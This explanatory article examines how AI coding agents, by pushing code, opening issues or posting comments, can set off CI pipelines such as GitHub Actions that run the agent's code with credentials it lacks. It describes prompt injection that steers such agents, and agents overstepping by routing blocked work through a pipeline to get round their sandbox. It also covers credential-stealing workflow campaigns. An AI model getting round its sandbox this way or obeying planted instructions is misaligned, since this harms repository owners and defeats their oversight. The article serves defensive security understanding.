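# Second-order execution: when AI agents set off CI pipelines and other automation

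## What second-order execution is

Second-order execution happens when an AI agent's action causes another automated system to run code with that system's own privileges. The agent may have very few privileges. It only needs to be able to change something, usually a file in a code repository, that another program will later execute.

In an ordinary case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the way an application calculates dates. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, gives its own cloud agent a short-lived environment behind a firewall. That agent can push (upload) its changes only to branches reserved for it, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations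 of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. A branch is a separate line of work that leaves the main version of the code unchanged. The developer's agent corrects the function, adds a test and pushes both.

So far the agent has run nothing outside the sandbox. Then a second computer downloads the branch and runs the tests, which runs the code the agent just wrote. That computer holds a database password and a token that can write to the repository, neither of which the agent has.

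The second computer is part of a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and releases software when something changes in a repository. The terms below come from GitHub Actions, GitHub's widely used platform for this. A workflow is a file in the repository that specifies the steps to perform and the events that start them. An event that starts a workflow is a trigger, in this case the push. Each execution of a workflow is a run, and the machine that executes it is a runner. A run consists of one or more jobs, each a series of steps on a single runner. GitHub supplies newly created virtual machines as runners, but an organisation can also use machines in its own data centre. A machine inside a company's network can often reach services that nobody listed as a permission.

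Runs use two kinds of credentials, job tokens and secrets. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a job token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets the job act only on the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, and on GitHub's own machines it lasts at most six hours. A secret is a longer-lived credential stored for the automation to use, such as the key for publishing a software package. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a run can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it. A privileged run is one that can read secrets or write to the repository.

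In the date fix, the tests ran on the runner rather than in the agent's sandbox. When an agent runs a command itself, the command gets whatever the agent's own environment offers. The documentation for the code editor VS Code gives the general rule: "Access and credentials apply where the tools run." The tests therefore ran with the runner's credentials, and the sandbox did not affect them.

An agent running inside a pipeline can perform both first-order and second-order execution. An agentic workflow has an AI agent as one of its steps, and *GitInject* (2026) describes such agents as holding the job token, executing commands on the runner and, in some configurations, triggering further workflows. The commands are first-order execution because the agent already has the run's privileges. If the agent triggers a further workflow that runs with different credentials, that is second-order execution.

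Second-order execution also differs from a sandbox escape, in which an agent (or an attacker behind it) defeats the isolation, normally through a flaw in the software that provides it. In the date fix, everything worked as intended. The sandbox was meant to allow pushes and did, the repository accepted the push, and the pipeline tested the new branch as its owners had configured it to. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), which describes pipelines as "privilege amplification" mechanisms, explicitly assumes that virtual machines, interfaces and workflows all operate correctly and that the risk lies in how agents use them. This is awkward for defenders because there is no bug to patch, and a thorough test of the sandbox would find nothing wrong.

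### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, the classic 1988 account of it, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

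The compiler used its own right to write to the billing file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the licence from the engineers, and had no way to keep them apart or specify which one to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program in this position, using its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

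Hardy insists that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler its licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Pipelines go wrong in the same way. A workflow that tests every branch is harmless while it holds no credentials, and may be acceptable with credentials while only trusted employees can push. Then a maintainer adds a database password so that one more test can run, or an administrator gives an agent the right to push. Either change can make the workflow unsafe, even though its file hasn't changed.

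The pipeline is easier to misuse than the compiler in one respect, because an agent that pushes code chooses what the pipeline executes, while Tymshare's customer could choose only where the compiler's output went.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing records because no customer had one. Applied to pipelines, this suggests that code from an agent should run with only the capabilities the agent could have supplied. That works for many tests, but not for a test that needs the database.

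A privileged pipeline that tests unreviewed branches does by design what the strict integrity policy in Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) forbids. Under that policy, a process may read only material at least as trustworthy as itself. Executing code counts as reading it, so a high-integrity process may never run low-integrity code. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to the integrity of information flows, which was Biba's concern.

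### Permission and authority

The agent in the opening case brought about more than its rights allowed it to do directly. Computer security distinguishes between permission, which is what a program may do directly, and authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. Miller and Shapiro drew this distinction in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), adapting it from work by Bishop and Snyder in 1979, and Miller developed it in his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*.

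Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and a password file. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but has permission to send Alice messages. If Alice writes to the file any text that Bob sends, then Bob has authority to write to the file, even though nobody has broken a rule or granted Bob anything. That authority comes from the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour, so no list of permissions will show it.

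Alan Karp, a computer scientist, gave a more everyday example in a mailing-list discussion that began with Nicol (2026), in *Permity*. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a website's home page, but the server sends its contents to anyone who asks. An analysis of permissions alone would wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp also points out that a program's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, if a service it calls starts to behave differently. This is the other side of Hardy's licence example. An organisation can review an agent's permissions every month, find them unchanged, and not notice that a colleague has added the publishing key to the test workflow.

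Miller sorts the possible ways of checking access by whether they can give a false all-clear. Reading the list of current permissions is trivial and unsafe, since indirect access doesn't appear in it. The true answer, the authority that a program will eventually have, depends on the behaviour of every program along the way, and in general nobody can compute it. What one can compute is a larger set that is sure to contain the true one. If an access is missing from the larger set, it is missing in reality too. The price is false alarms, and the more one knows about how the programs in between behave, the fewer there are. (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions for these sets, which the thesis had described informally.)

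For an agent and the pipelines around it, the larger set is simple to build. Start with the agent's own permissions. Add the permissions of every run whose content the agent can influence. Then add those of every run whose content the runs already counted can influence, and repeat until a round adds nothing. In symbols, with P for the agent's permissions and Aₙ for the set after n rounds:

A₀ = P

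Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ the permissions of every run that will happen and that the agent, or a run counted by round n, can influence

The set never shrinks and the number of runs to consider is finite, so the process must stop. The final set is an upper bound on the agent's authority because any influence over a run counts as full use of its permissions. An agent that could alter only the wording of a log message would count the same as one that could rewrite the script.

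A toy example shows how the count grows. An agent has two permissions: it can read the repository and push to its own branches. Each push starts a test run that executes the branch. The test run has three permissions that the agent lacks: it can query a test database, read the licence key for a commercial library and post comments on the repository. It also leaves compiled components in a shared store, to save time later. Every night, a release run takes the reviewed code from the main branch, fetches compiled components from that store and ships the product. It has two more permissions: it can sign and publish a release. The store counts here as a connection between the runs, not as a permission.

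| Round | What the round adds | Total with the store | Total without the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent's own permissions (2) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | The test run's permissions (3) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | The release run's permissions (2), by way of the store | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Nothing | 7 | 5 |

An audit of the agent would show two permissions, but it effectively has seven, and the last two it gains let it reach customers. Without the shared store, the release run would build everything from reviewed code, and the agent would have only five.

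If the owners keep the store but remove the test run's three permissions, the total falls to four. That looks better than five, but the four include signing and publishing. A run with no valuable permissions of its own can still provide a way to reach a run that has them.

### Three conditions

An agent gains something from a run only when three conditions hold: the run will happen, the agent can influence what it executes, and the run has privileges that the agent lacks. If a condition fails for one run, the agent may still gain something from another. These conditions closely resemble those in Miller's example, where Bob needed a way to reach Alice, Alice had to act on what Bob sent, and Alice had to hold a permission that Bob did not.

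GitHub's default for its own coding agent controls whether workflows run at all. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), the platform treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows wait until a person clicks a button to approve them. GitHub requires approval because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions, which was also the concern in the opening case. Until someone approves, the agent's code runs only in the sandbox. The same announcement introduced a setting that lets administrators skip the approval step, because waiting delays finding out whether the tests pass.

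An agent can start a run without influencing what it does. One of GitHub's stock examples is a workflow that adds a label to every new issue (an entry in a repository's list of bugs and requests). If the label is always the same and the workflow reads nothing from the issue, an agent can trigger any number of privileged runs by opening issues, but it can't change what they do. If the workflow reads the issue's text and acts on it, the agent can influence the run through what it writes there.

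The gap in privilege can also be absent. Dependabot is GitHub's automated tool for proposing updates to the outside software that a project depends on. For some runs connected with its pull requests (proposals to merge a branch), GitHub supplies a read-only job token and no secrets. The proposed code still executes, but with little access to misuse. The amount of access depends on the runner as well as the credentials, because a machine on an internal network has privileges beyond those the token grants.

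None of the conditions requires the agent to start the run. In the toy example, the agent could not start the release run, which began every night on a schedule. People can also start GitHub workflows by hand or by merging a pull request, and other programs can start them by sending a request. The agent's content may execute hours after its session has ended, in a run recorded in the logs as started by a timer or a person. A list of only the workflows an agent can trigger will therefore leave out others that could execute its content.

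### Errors, steering and overstepping

Security engineers use the term "poisoned pipeline execution" for an attack that gets a pipeline to run what the attacker has chosen. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) describes it in terms of attackers who manipulate a pipeline's configuration. Second-order execution is broader because it doesn't require an attacker. An agent's reasons don't affect what it can cause, but which safeguards help depends a good deal on how the harmful change came about.

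The agent may simply make a mistake. Suppose it writes a test that first empties a database, assuming the connection leads to a throwaway copy. That is true in the sandbox, where the test passes, but on the runner the same code connects to a database that three other teams are using. Goel calls such agents "benign but fallible", meaning that they act in line with their training and instructions but misread intentions and make errors. Filters that look for malicious text won't catch this kind of mistake, because the test contains no malicious text.

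In other cases an outsider steers the agent through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as the same kind of text, with no reliable marker to separate them. The outsider may need very little access. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can open issues, submit pull requests or post comments, depending on the workflow, but cannot modify workflow files or protected branches, or access secrets. When such an attacker's text steers an agent that can push, the agent and the pipeline both become confused deputies, because the attacker uses first the agent's right to push and then the credentials of the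 run that the push starts.

In an experiment, Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including a command shell and a tool for running pipelines. With no safeguards, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs. The sample is tiny, and the result covers only one model in one deliberately unprotected setup.

An agent can also overstep with nobody steering it, when it understands the task but goes beyond what its owners meant to allow in pursuing it. For example, an agent that cannot reach a service from its sandbox might route the work through the pipeline, which does have access. Its owners would probably say it had circumvented the sandbox, but to the agent this may look like the next sensible step, much as an employee might borrow a colleague's key card to meet a deadline.

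Evidence for this last kind of behaviour is thinner. In another part of Goel's experiment, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent used the command shell in four of the ten runs. The sample is small, and using a shell where a file tool would do is very different from using a pipeline to get round a restriction. Still, the result suggests that an agent will sometimes use a more powerful tool than it needs if one is available, and a pipeline is such a tool for an agent that can push code.

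## What starts a run, and whose privileges it gets

A push is only one way an agent can start a pipeline. GitHub Actions can respond to almost any event in a repository, and a coding agent causes many such events during ordinary work. How much that matters depends on the run's privileges, which GitHub sets mostly by how the change arrived and hardly at all by what it contains.

### The triggers within an agent's reach

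According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a push starts every workflow that responds to pushes, including one that exists only on the pushed branch. Owners can limit this by branch or file, for example, so that only pushes to the main branch start the tests. Pushing a tag, a name attached to one version of the code, also counts as a push. Many projects publish their software whenever someone pushes a tag with a version number.

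Opening a pull request also starts runs, and by default every later update to it does too. GitHub runs these workflows on a trial merge, a temporary combination of the proposed change and the branch it would join, to test whether the two work together. GitHub also takes the workflow file from the trial merge. If the change conflicts with the branch, GitHub can't make the trial merge and the workflows don't run.

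An agent can start a workflow without changing any code, by opening or editing an issue or by posting, editing or deleting a comment. One action can also start several runs. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a workflow that runs when someone opens an issue or adds a label to one. If someone opens an issue with two labels, GitHub starts three runs, one for the issue and one for each label.

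Publishing a release has its own trigger, and so does starting a workflow "manually". Despite its name, the manual trigger also works from a command line and through the API that other programs use to control GitHub, so an agent with a suitable credential can use it. The caller chooses which branch the workflow runs on and can pass it up to 65,535 characters of input. A similar trigger lets systems outside GitHub start a workflow and send it data.

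A workflow can also start when another workflow finishes, so the agent needs to set off only the first. The second starts whether the first succeeded or failed, unless its author added a condition, and it can have secrets and write access even if the first had neither. GitHub designed it this way so that owners could run a risky step without privileges and do the privileged part afterwards. GitHub limits these chains to three levels.

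A scheduled workflow runs without anyone triggering it, as often as every five minutes, on the latest commit (saved version) of the repository's default branch, usually called main. It picks up an agent's code once somebody merges that code into the branch. GitHub still associates each scheduled run with a user, who may be the last person to have changed the default branch setting. The runs can continue under that user's name long after the organisation has removed the user.

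These triggers differ in which version of the workflow file they use:

| What happens | Where the workflow file comes from |
|---|---|
| The agent pushes a commit or a tag | The pushed branch or tag |
| The agent opens or updates a pull request | The trial merge |
| The agent opens or labels an issue, or posts a comment | The default branch |
| The agent publishes a release | The tagged version |
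| The agent starts a workflow manually | The branch or tag the agent chooses |
| Another workflow finishes | The default branch |
| A scheduled time arrives | The default branch |

An agent with permission to edit workflows can change the automation if the run uses the workflow file from the agent's own branch. If the file comes from the default branch, the agent can influence the run only through what the workflow reads or downloads, such as the text of a comment.

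By default, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows. GitHub (2026) introduced a preview of rules that separate permission to start workflows from write access. Administrators can specify which events may start a run and who may start one, including individual users, apps, Copilot (GitHub's own agent) and Dependabot. A company could use these rules to let an agent contribute code without letting it start the pipeline. But the agent's code may still execute later, when a colleague merges it or a scheduled run uses it.

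### The rule against loops

On GitHub, most events that a workflow run causes with its job token don't start another run. This prevents loops. Without the rule, a workflow that formats every push and pushes the result back could keep triggering itself. The rule also means that when a workflow pushes code with its job token, the tests that normally follow a push don't start.

There are two kinds of exception. The first is a request to start a workflow through the manual trigger or the trigger for outside systems, which always works. Someone who writes such a request into a workflow presumably wants the second run. The second exception is for pull requests. Since June 2026, when a run uses its job token to open, update or reopen a pull request, GitHub creates the usual runs but holds them until a person with write access approves. Before then it didn't create them, and GitHub's *Bot-created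 pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) explains that people could accidentally merge a bot's pull request that no pipeline had tested.

The rule doesn't apply to other credentials. A workflow can instead use a personal access token, which lets a program act as a particular person, or a token belonging to a GitHub App, a registered integration with its own identity. In GitHub's example, two nearly identical workflows add a label to each new issue. A label added with a personal token starts every workflow that responds to labels, while one added with the job token starts none. Pull requests made with a personal or app token also skip the approval that GitHub requires for those made with the job token.

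This is because GitHub can recognise a job token as belonging to a run, so it can attribute the event to automation. The loop rule treats a push made with Maria's personal token as a push by Maria. GitHub recommends these other credentials to owners who want one workflow to set off another, and there are good reasons to want that.

When an agent works inside a pipeline, whether its actions start another run can depend on which token it uses. Two agentic workflows may have the same instructions and triggers, yet one agent's pushes start the release pipeline and the other's don't, depending on their tokens. Someone reviewing these workflows would need to know which credential the agent's step uses as well as which events start each workflow.

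The loop rule is a poor security boundary. GitHub says it is meant to stop people from "accidentally creating recursive workflow runs", and an agent that can send dispatch requests with its job token can start further runs without breaking the rule.

### Fixing a failed run

GitHub sells one useful loop as a feature. When a job fails, a subscriber can press a button on the page that shows its logs. According to GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max*, the Copilot agent, working in its own cloud environment, then investigates the failure, pushes a fix to the branch and asks the subscriber to review it.

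Pushing a fix triggers another run. If the fix is wrong, that run fails too, and the agent can work from the new log. For example, if a test fails because the runner lacks a library, the agent adds the library. The next run gets further and fails on a configuration file, which the agent then edits. Each run executes new code on a machine that the agent can't log in to and returns some information about what happened there, so the agent learns about the runner even if nobody intended it to explore.

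By default, GitHub requires a person to approve each run that Copilot's pushes create. If an administrator turns approval off, each push can start the next run immediately. The loop rule doesn't prevent this, because Copilot works outside the run and its pushes do create runs. If an agent works inside the run and pushes with the job token, its fix starts no new tests, and the loop ends after one round unless the owners give the agent another credential or make the workflow send a dispatch request.

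### Forks and branches

Anyone can fork a public repository, which makes a copy under their own account, and open a pull request from the fork. GitHub runs the workflows for that pull request with a read-only job token and withholds other secrets. These restrictions don't apply to a pull request from a branch inside the repository. adnanthekhan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes runs on these branches as privileged because they can read any secret that the workflow file specifies and can have a job token with write access.

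The difference comes from the trial merge. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that a pull request from a fork lets someone without write access control the workflow file as well as the code. That person could use any credentials in the run. GitHub therefore assumes that the file may be malicious and gives the run very few privileges.

CI trusts code from people with write access to the repository, which makes sense for employees. It also trusts code that an agent pushes to a branch in the same repository, even if the agent has just read comments from strangers. If the owners make the agent work from a fork of a public repository instead, its pull requests get the restricted run, whatever led the agent to write the code. However, tests that need a secret won't work.

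In private repositories, workflows for pull requests from forks run only if the owners have enabled them. GitHub also lets owners require approval from someone with write permission before running workflows for people without it. These controls rely on where code came from to tell outsiders from insiders. That is less reliable with agents, because an outsider may have influenced code that arrives on an insider's branch.

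### pull_request_target

Maintainers of public projects wanted to label incoming pull requests and reply to them automatically, but runs from forks were restricted to a read-only token, which allows neither. GitHub (2021) says it added the pull_request_target trigger to solve this. The trigger responds to the same events as pull_request but follows different rules for which code runs and with which credentials.

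A run triggered by `pull_request` takes its workflow file and code from the trial merge, and it gets few privileges if the pull request comes from a fork. A run triggered by `pull_request_target` takes its workflow file from the repository's default branch, and its code too unless the workflow specifies otherwise. Since the repository's maintainers control both, an outsider can trigger the run but can't choose what it executes, so GitHub lets it use secrets and a token with write access.

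This is safe until a maintainer wants to test the outsider's code with a secret, for example to fetch a library from a private store. The maintainer sets up the privileged run to download the proposed code and then build or test it. The outsider now satisfies all three conditions for gaining something from a run. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". Downloading the code is harmless, but the boundary fails when a later step executes it. That step can be hard to spot, since installing a project's libraries or reading its configuration may execute code that came with the pull request.

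The approval rules for forks don't help here. RunsOn, a company that sells runners, points out that a pull_request_target workflow starts as soon as anyone, even a first-time contributor, opens or updates a pull request. The trigger was meant for workflows that never execute the contributor's code, which have little need for approval.

For several years, GitHub took the workflow from whichever branch the pull request targeted, and the person opening the pull request chooses that branch. If a maintainer fixed a dangerous workflow on the main branch but an old copy remained on a forgotten release branch, a pull request targeting the release branch would still run the old copy. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from December 8, 2025 these workflows would always come from the default branch, so a fix there now covers the whole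 repository. adnanthekhan notes that the change also further closed off a way an outsider could have run a workflow that Copilot had written on its own branch.

GitHub corrected a related rule at the same time. Owners can attach secrets to an environment, such as "production", and specify which branches may use it. For pull requests, GitHub used to check the name of the branch containing the proposed change, but whoever proposes the change can choose that name. It now checks the reference on which the run executes, which is the default branch for pull_request_target and the trial merge for pull_request.

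Neither change stops a current workflow from running an outsider's code. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of checkout, the standard step for downloading code to a runner, that refuses the most common ways of fetching such code. The refusal covers only that step, and a workflow's author can switch it off. GitHub then decided that from December 2, 2026, public repositories would block pull_request_target unless their owners had explicitly allowed it. Private repositories are exempt (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

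Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, describe removing such triggers from the Python Software Foundation's repositories and list several attacks on Python packages that investigators traced to pull_request_target. Those attacks make the block easy to justify. But GitHub acknowledges that a workflow started by a comment, or by the completion of another workflow, is also vulnerable in the same way if it has secrets and executes code from a fork.

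### What the job token can do by default

The route determines how far GitHub trusts a run, but for a branch in the same repository, the job token's permissions depend on settings. Houwing (2026) recalls in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that in the early years every workflow received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. A workflow could also approve pull requests, which was enough to satisfy a rule requiring approval before merging.

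GitHub added ways to limit workflow permissions in stages. From April 2021, according to GitHub (2021), a workflow could list the permissions it needed and would be refused any others. For workflows without a list, administrators could choose between read/write access and permission only to read the repository's contents, with read/write remaining the default. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to stop workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval enabled to avoid breaking existing workflows.

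GitHub made workflow tokens read-only by default for new customers in February 2023, but left existing enterprises, organisations and repositories as they were (GitHub, 2023). A new repository inherits its setting from the organisation that owns it, and an organisation may in turn inherit from an enterprise. A company that joined in 2019 and never changed the setting may therefore still give workflows write access in a repository it creates today. In June 2023, GitHub (2023) reported that "a significant number of workflows" still had tokens with full write access that they didn't need.

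A workflow on a branch in the same repository can give its token broader permissions than the default. On a push, GitHub reads those permissions from the pushed version of the workflow file, so an agent that can edit workflows may also be able to change them. But a pull request from a public fork gets a read-only token, whatever permissions its workflow sets.

This means that the upper bound on an agent's authority, described in the previous section, can depend as much on the organisation's age as on anything the agent does. Two repositories with identical workflow files and identical agents may give those agents quite different authority, possibly because of a setting that nobody has checked in years.

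### Cloud roles and the machine itself

Many pipelines need to change something outside GitHub, typically by installing a new version of a program on servers rented from a cloud provider. Owners used to store a long-lived cloud password as a secret. Since 2021, as Houwing recounts, GitHub has also supported OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. GitHub issues the run a signed statement that identifies it, including its repository and branch. The cloud provider checks whether the statement meets conditions set by the owner and, if it does, gives the run temporary credentials for a role.

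This leaves no stored cloud password to steal, which is an improvement, but the cloud provider's settings now determine who gets the privilege. If the condition there mentions only the repository, a test run on an agent's branch may qualify for the role meant for releases. Requiring the main branch as well would exclude that run. The repository's list of secrets looks the same in both cases.

An organisation that supplies its own runners may reuse the same machine from one job to the next. GitHub warns that such a machine is not guaranteed to be clean. It also warns that anyone who can fork the repository and open a pull request can compromise the runner's environment, and in a public repository practically anybody can do this.

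On a self-hosted machine, a read-only token gives little protection. If the organisation doesn't wipe the machine after an outsider's run, whatever that run left behind may still be there when a job with better credentials runs. The machine's access to an internal network is also a risk. GitHub recommends limiting that access on self-hosted machines that run Dependabot, in case one downloads a library that somebody has tampered with.

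### One change by four routes

A public repository might have a workflow that installs the project's libraries and runs its tests on every pull request, using a database password stored as an ordinary secret. An outsider, a colleague, Dependabot or Copilot could propose the same one-line change, which raises the version number of one library. The table shows what the resulting run gets for each of them on the ordinary pull_request trigger, using GitHub's own machines.

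| Who proposes the line | Job token | Secrets | Approval before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider, from a fork | Read-only | None | Usually required for a first-time contributor |
| A colleague, from a branch in the repository | Whatever the workflow or the default setting grants, possibly write access | Any that the workflow specifies | Not required |
| Dependabot | Read-only, unless the workflow raises it | Only those stored separately for Dependabot | Not normally required |
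| Copilot | As for a colleague | As for a colleague | Required, unless an administrator has turned this off |

Suppose an attacker has taken over the library and the new version steals passwords. The workflow installs it and the tests execute it. If the change came from an outsider or from Dependabot, the run has no database password to steal. If a colleague made the same change in good faith, the library can steal the password and may also be able to write to the repository. If Copilot made the change, the outcome depends on whether someone approves the run, and one new version number gives a reviewer little basis for that decision.

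In April 2021, GitHub began requiring maintainers to approve workflow runs from first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021). GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* asks the maintainer to inspect the proposed changes first and to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. This is sensible, but it wouldn't catch the library, because the workflow file hasn't changed.

In March 2021, GitHub (2021) began treating Dependabot's runs as if they came from a fork, in private repositories as well as public ones, to keep compromised libraries from capturing secrets. This broke some legitimate workflows, because many projects need a password to download their own private libraries. That November, GitHub (2021) gave Dependabot's runs access to a separate set of secrets, where owners can include a password for downloading libraries and leave out the one for publishing releases. In December, GitHub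 (2021) extended the restrictions to more triggers, including some uses of pull_request_target.

According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows*, rerunning a workflow that Dependabot triggered gives it the same privileges as the original run, even if the person who reruns it has wider rights. Owners can still lift the restrictions by giving the token more permissions, copying secrets into Dependabot's set or using `pull_request_target`, all of which the guide presents as remedies for failing workflows. An owner who hurries to fix each failure this way can end up removing most of the protection.

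The restriction also ends once a colleague merges Dependabot's change. Any workflow that runs on pushes to the main branch then installs the same library with that branch's normal privileges. The restricted run gives people a chance to notice a problem before the merge, but a library that does harm only after the tests would go undetected.

GitHub runs Dependabot's code immediately with few privileges, but holds Copilot's code for approval and then runs it with many. adnanthekhan contrasts the two and describes manual approval as the only thing reducing the risk in Copilot's case. The difference is understandable, since Copilot's work is more varied and its tests are more likely to need real credentials. But if an administrator turns approval off, Copilot's code runs with a human colleague's privileges rather than Dependabot's restricted ones.

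### Other platforms

Jenkins is an older automation server that organisations run on their own machines. By default, it runs every build as an internal user called SYSTEM, which has full permissions within Jenkins, no matter who starts the build. Administrators can install a plugin that runs builds as the user who started them, which would limit an agent's builds to the rights of the agent's account.

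GitLab, a hosting platform like GitHub, has a mechanism specifically for agents, called composite identity. The agent acts through a service account (an account for a program), which GitLab links to the person who asked for the work. A request succeeds only if both the service account and the person have permission to make it. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, could use either of its two sources of authority for any file.

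Composite identity lets an agent do only what both the agent and the person making the request are allowed to do. This stops a junior employee from using an agent with broad access to read a project that is closed to that employee. It protects less when a senior engineer makes the request, because the engineer and the agent may share many permissions, and text planted by an outsider can steer the agent into using any of them. Composite identity also limits only the agent's own requests, so owners still have to check what a pipeline can do once the agent has started it.

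Forgejo, an open-source platform that organisations can host themselves, ties its approval of pull requests to their authors. A user with sufficient rights can approve an author's pending runs once, and a new commit then needs a new approval. According to Forgejo, the user can also always approve the author's runs, and can revoke that decision later. For a human contributor, a standing approval is a judgement about character and competence, based on several good contributions. An agent's account may have an equally good history, but its next change also depends on whatever the agent has just read, and a standing approval lets that change run without further review.

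## How content written by an agent becomes code in a pipeline

When a run starts on an agent's branch, the workflow file lists the steps, but other files determine what most of those steps do. A typical workflow installs the project's libraries, builds the program and runs the tests. The list of libraries, the build script and the tests are ordinary files in the repository, and an agent may edit any of them as part of a routine task.

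OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes poisoned pipeline execution among its top ten risks for CI/CD. In this attack, someone deliberately abuses this arrangement to make a pipeline run code of their choosing with the pipeline's credentials. MITRE ATT&CK's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, cites OWASP's list and describes direct, indirect and public forms of the attack. An agent's mistakes reach the pipeline by the same routes.

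### Direct, indirect and public poisoning

In the direct form, someone changes the pipeline's configuration, which on GitHub is a workflow file. This gives the most control, because whoever writes the file chooses the steps and can request any secret the run is allowed to read. It works only if the run uses the workflow file from the changed branch, as it does after a push.

In the indirect form, the attacker changes something the configuration executes, rather than the configuration itself. MITRE ATT&CK lists makefiles (files of build instructions), scripts, unit tests and linters (programs that check code for likely errors). The attacker can also change dependencies, or settings that make a tool load extra code. This gives the attacker less choice than the direct form, because they can use only the steps the workflow already performs and the secrets it already gives those steps. That may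 still be enough, because if the test step has a database password, every test can read it.

An attack is public if anyone can carry it out, including people with no rights in the repository. A public attack can also be indirect, as when a stranger's pull request changes a build script that a privileged run then executes.

An agent's permissions determine which of these forms matter. An agent that can push code but not edit workflows can use the indirect route. An agent that can only open issues and post comments can't change any file, but it may still influence a workflow that handles their text unsafely. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* points out that each form needs its own preventive measures, so owners who have dealt with the direct form have not yet dealt with the others.

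### Planting workflow files in bulk

Attackers used the direct form in a campaign called Megalodon. On May 18, 2026, they pushed more than 5,700 malicious commits to over 5,500 repositories within six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack*. The commits looked like the work of routine automation. Some added a workflow that would run on every push and pull request and steal any credentials it could find.

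In October, The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reported the security company Socket's finding that more than 500 accounts had been committing credential-stealing workflows since October 7. The wfx-loot campaign followed a month later, and Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* traces it to a wave of hijacked accounts.

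In the wfx-loot attack, the attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. It reports that the code executed in at least 1,835 of them, while The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) gives 1,806. By either count, researchers confirmed execution in about 3% of the repositories the attackers tried.

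Several ordinary things could explain the other 97%. Some projects don't use GitHub Actions, and others hold a newcomer's runs for approval. The count may also have missed some runs, since both figures are minimums. Execution doesn't prove theft either, because a run without secrets has little to steal. Still, the 3% amounted to more than 1,800 repositories, and the attempts took almost no effort once the attackers had the accounts.

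### Why protecting workflow files is not enough

Given these campaigns, a repository owner should lock the workflow files. The owner can deny an agent permission to edit them, or require a particular person to review any change to them. Either measure keeps that agent from putting harmful code directly into the workflow files, unless a reviewer approves it.

The indirect route stays open, because the workflow delegates most of its work to files outside the locked folder:

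| Step in the workflow | What determines the code that executes |
|---|---|
| Install the libraries | The list of libraries and versions, and any code that a library runs during installation |
| Build the program | The build script and the build tool's settings |
| Run the tests | The tests, the code they exercise and the test tool's settings |
| Check the code for errors | The checking tool's settings and any extensions they load |

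Suppose an agent has to correct how an online shop rounds prices. It edits the rounding function and adds a test. The workflow file does not change, so a rule that checks only that file will correctly report no change to the pipeline, but the next run will execute the agent's new code. The owner could also lock the build script and the list of libraries, which would help, but the tests would still execute the rounding function. Locking everything the pipeline executes would also lock the code the agent has to change.

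For this reason, MITRE ATT&CK's main advice is to avoid running unreviewed code in pipelines where possible, and otherwise to run it on isolated machines with no access to secrets.

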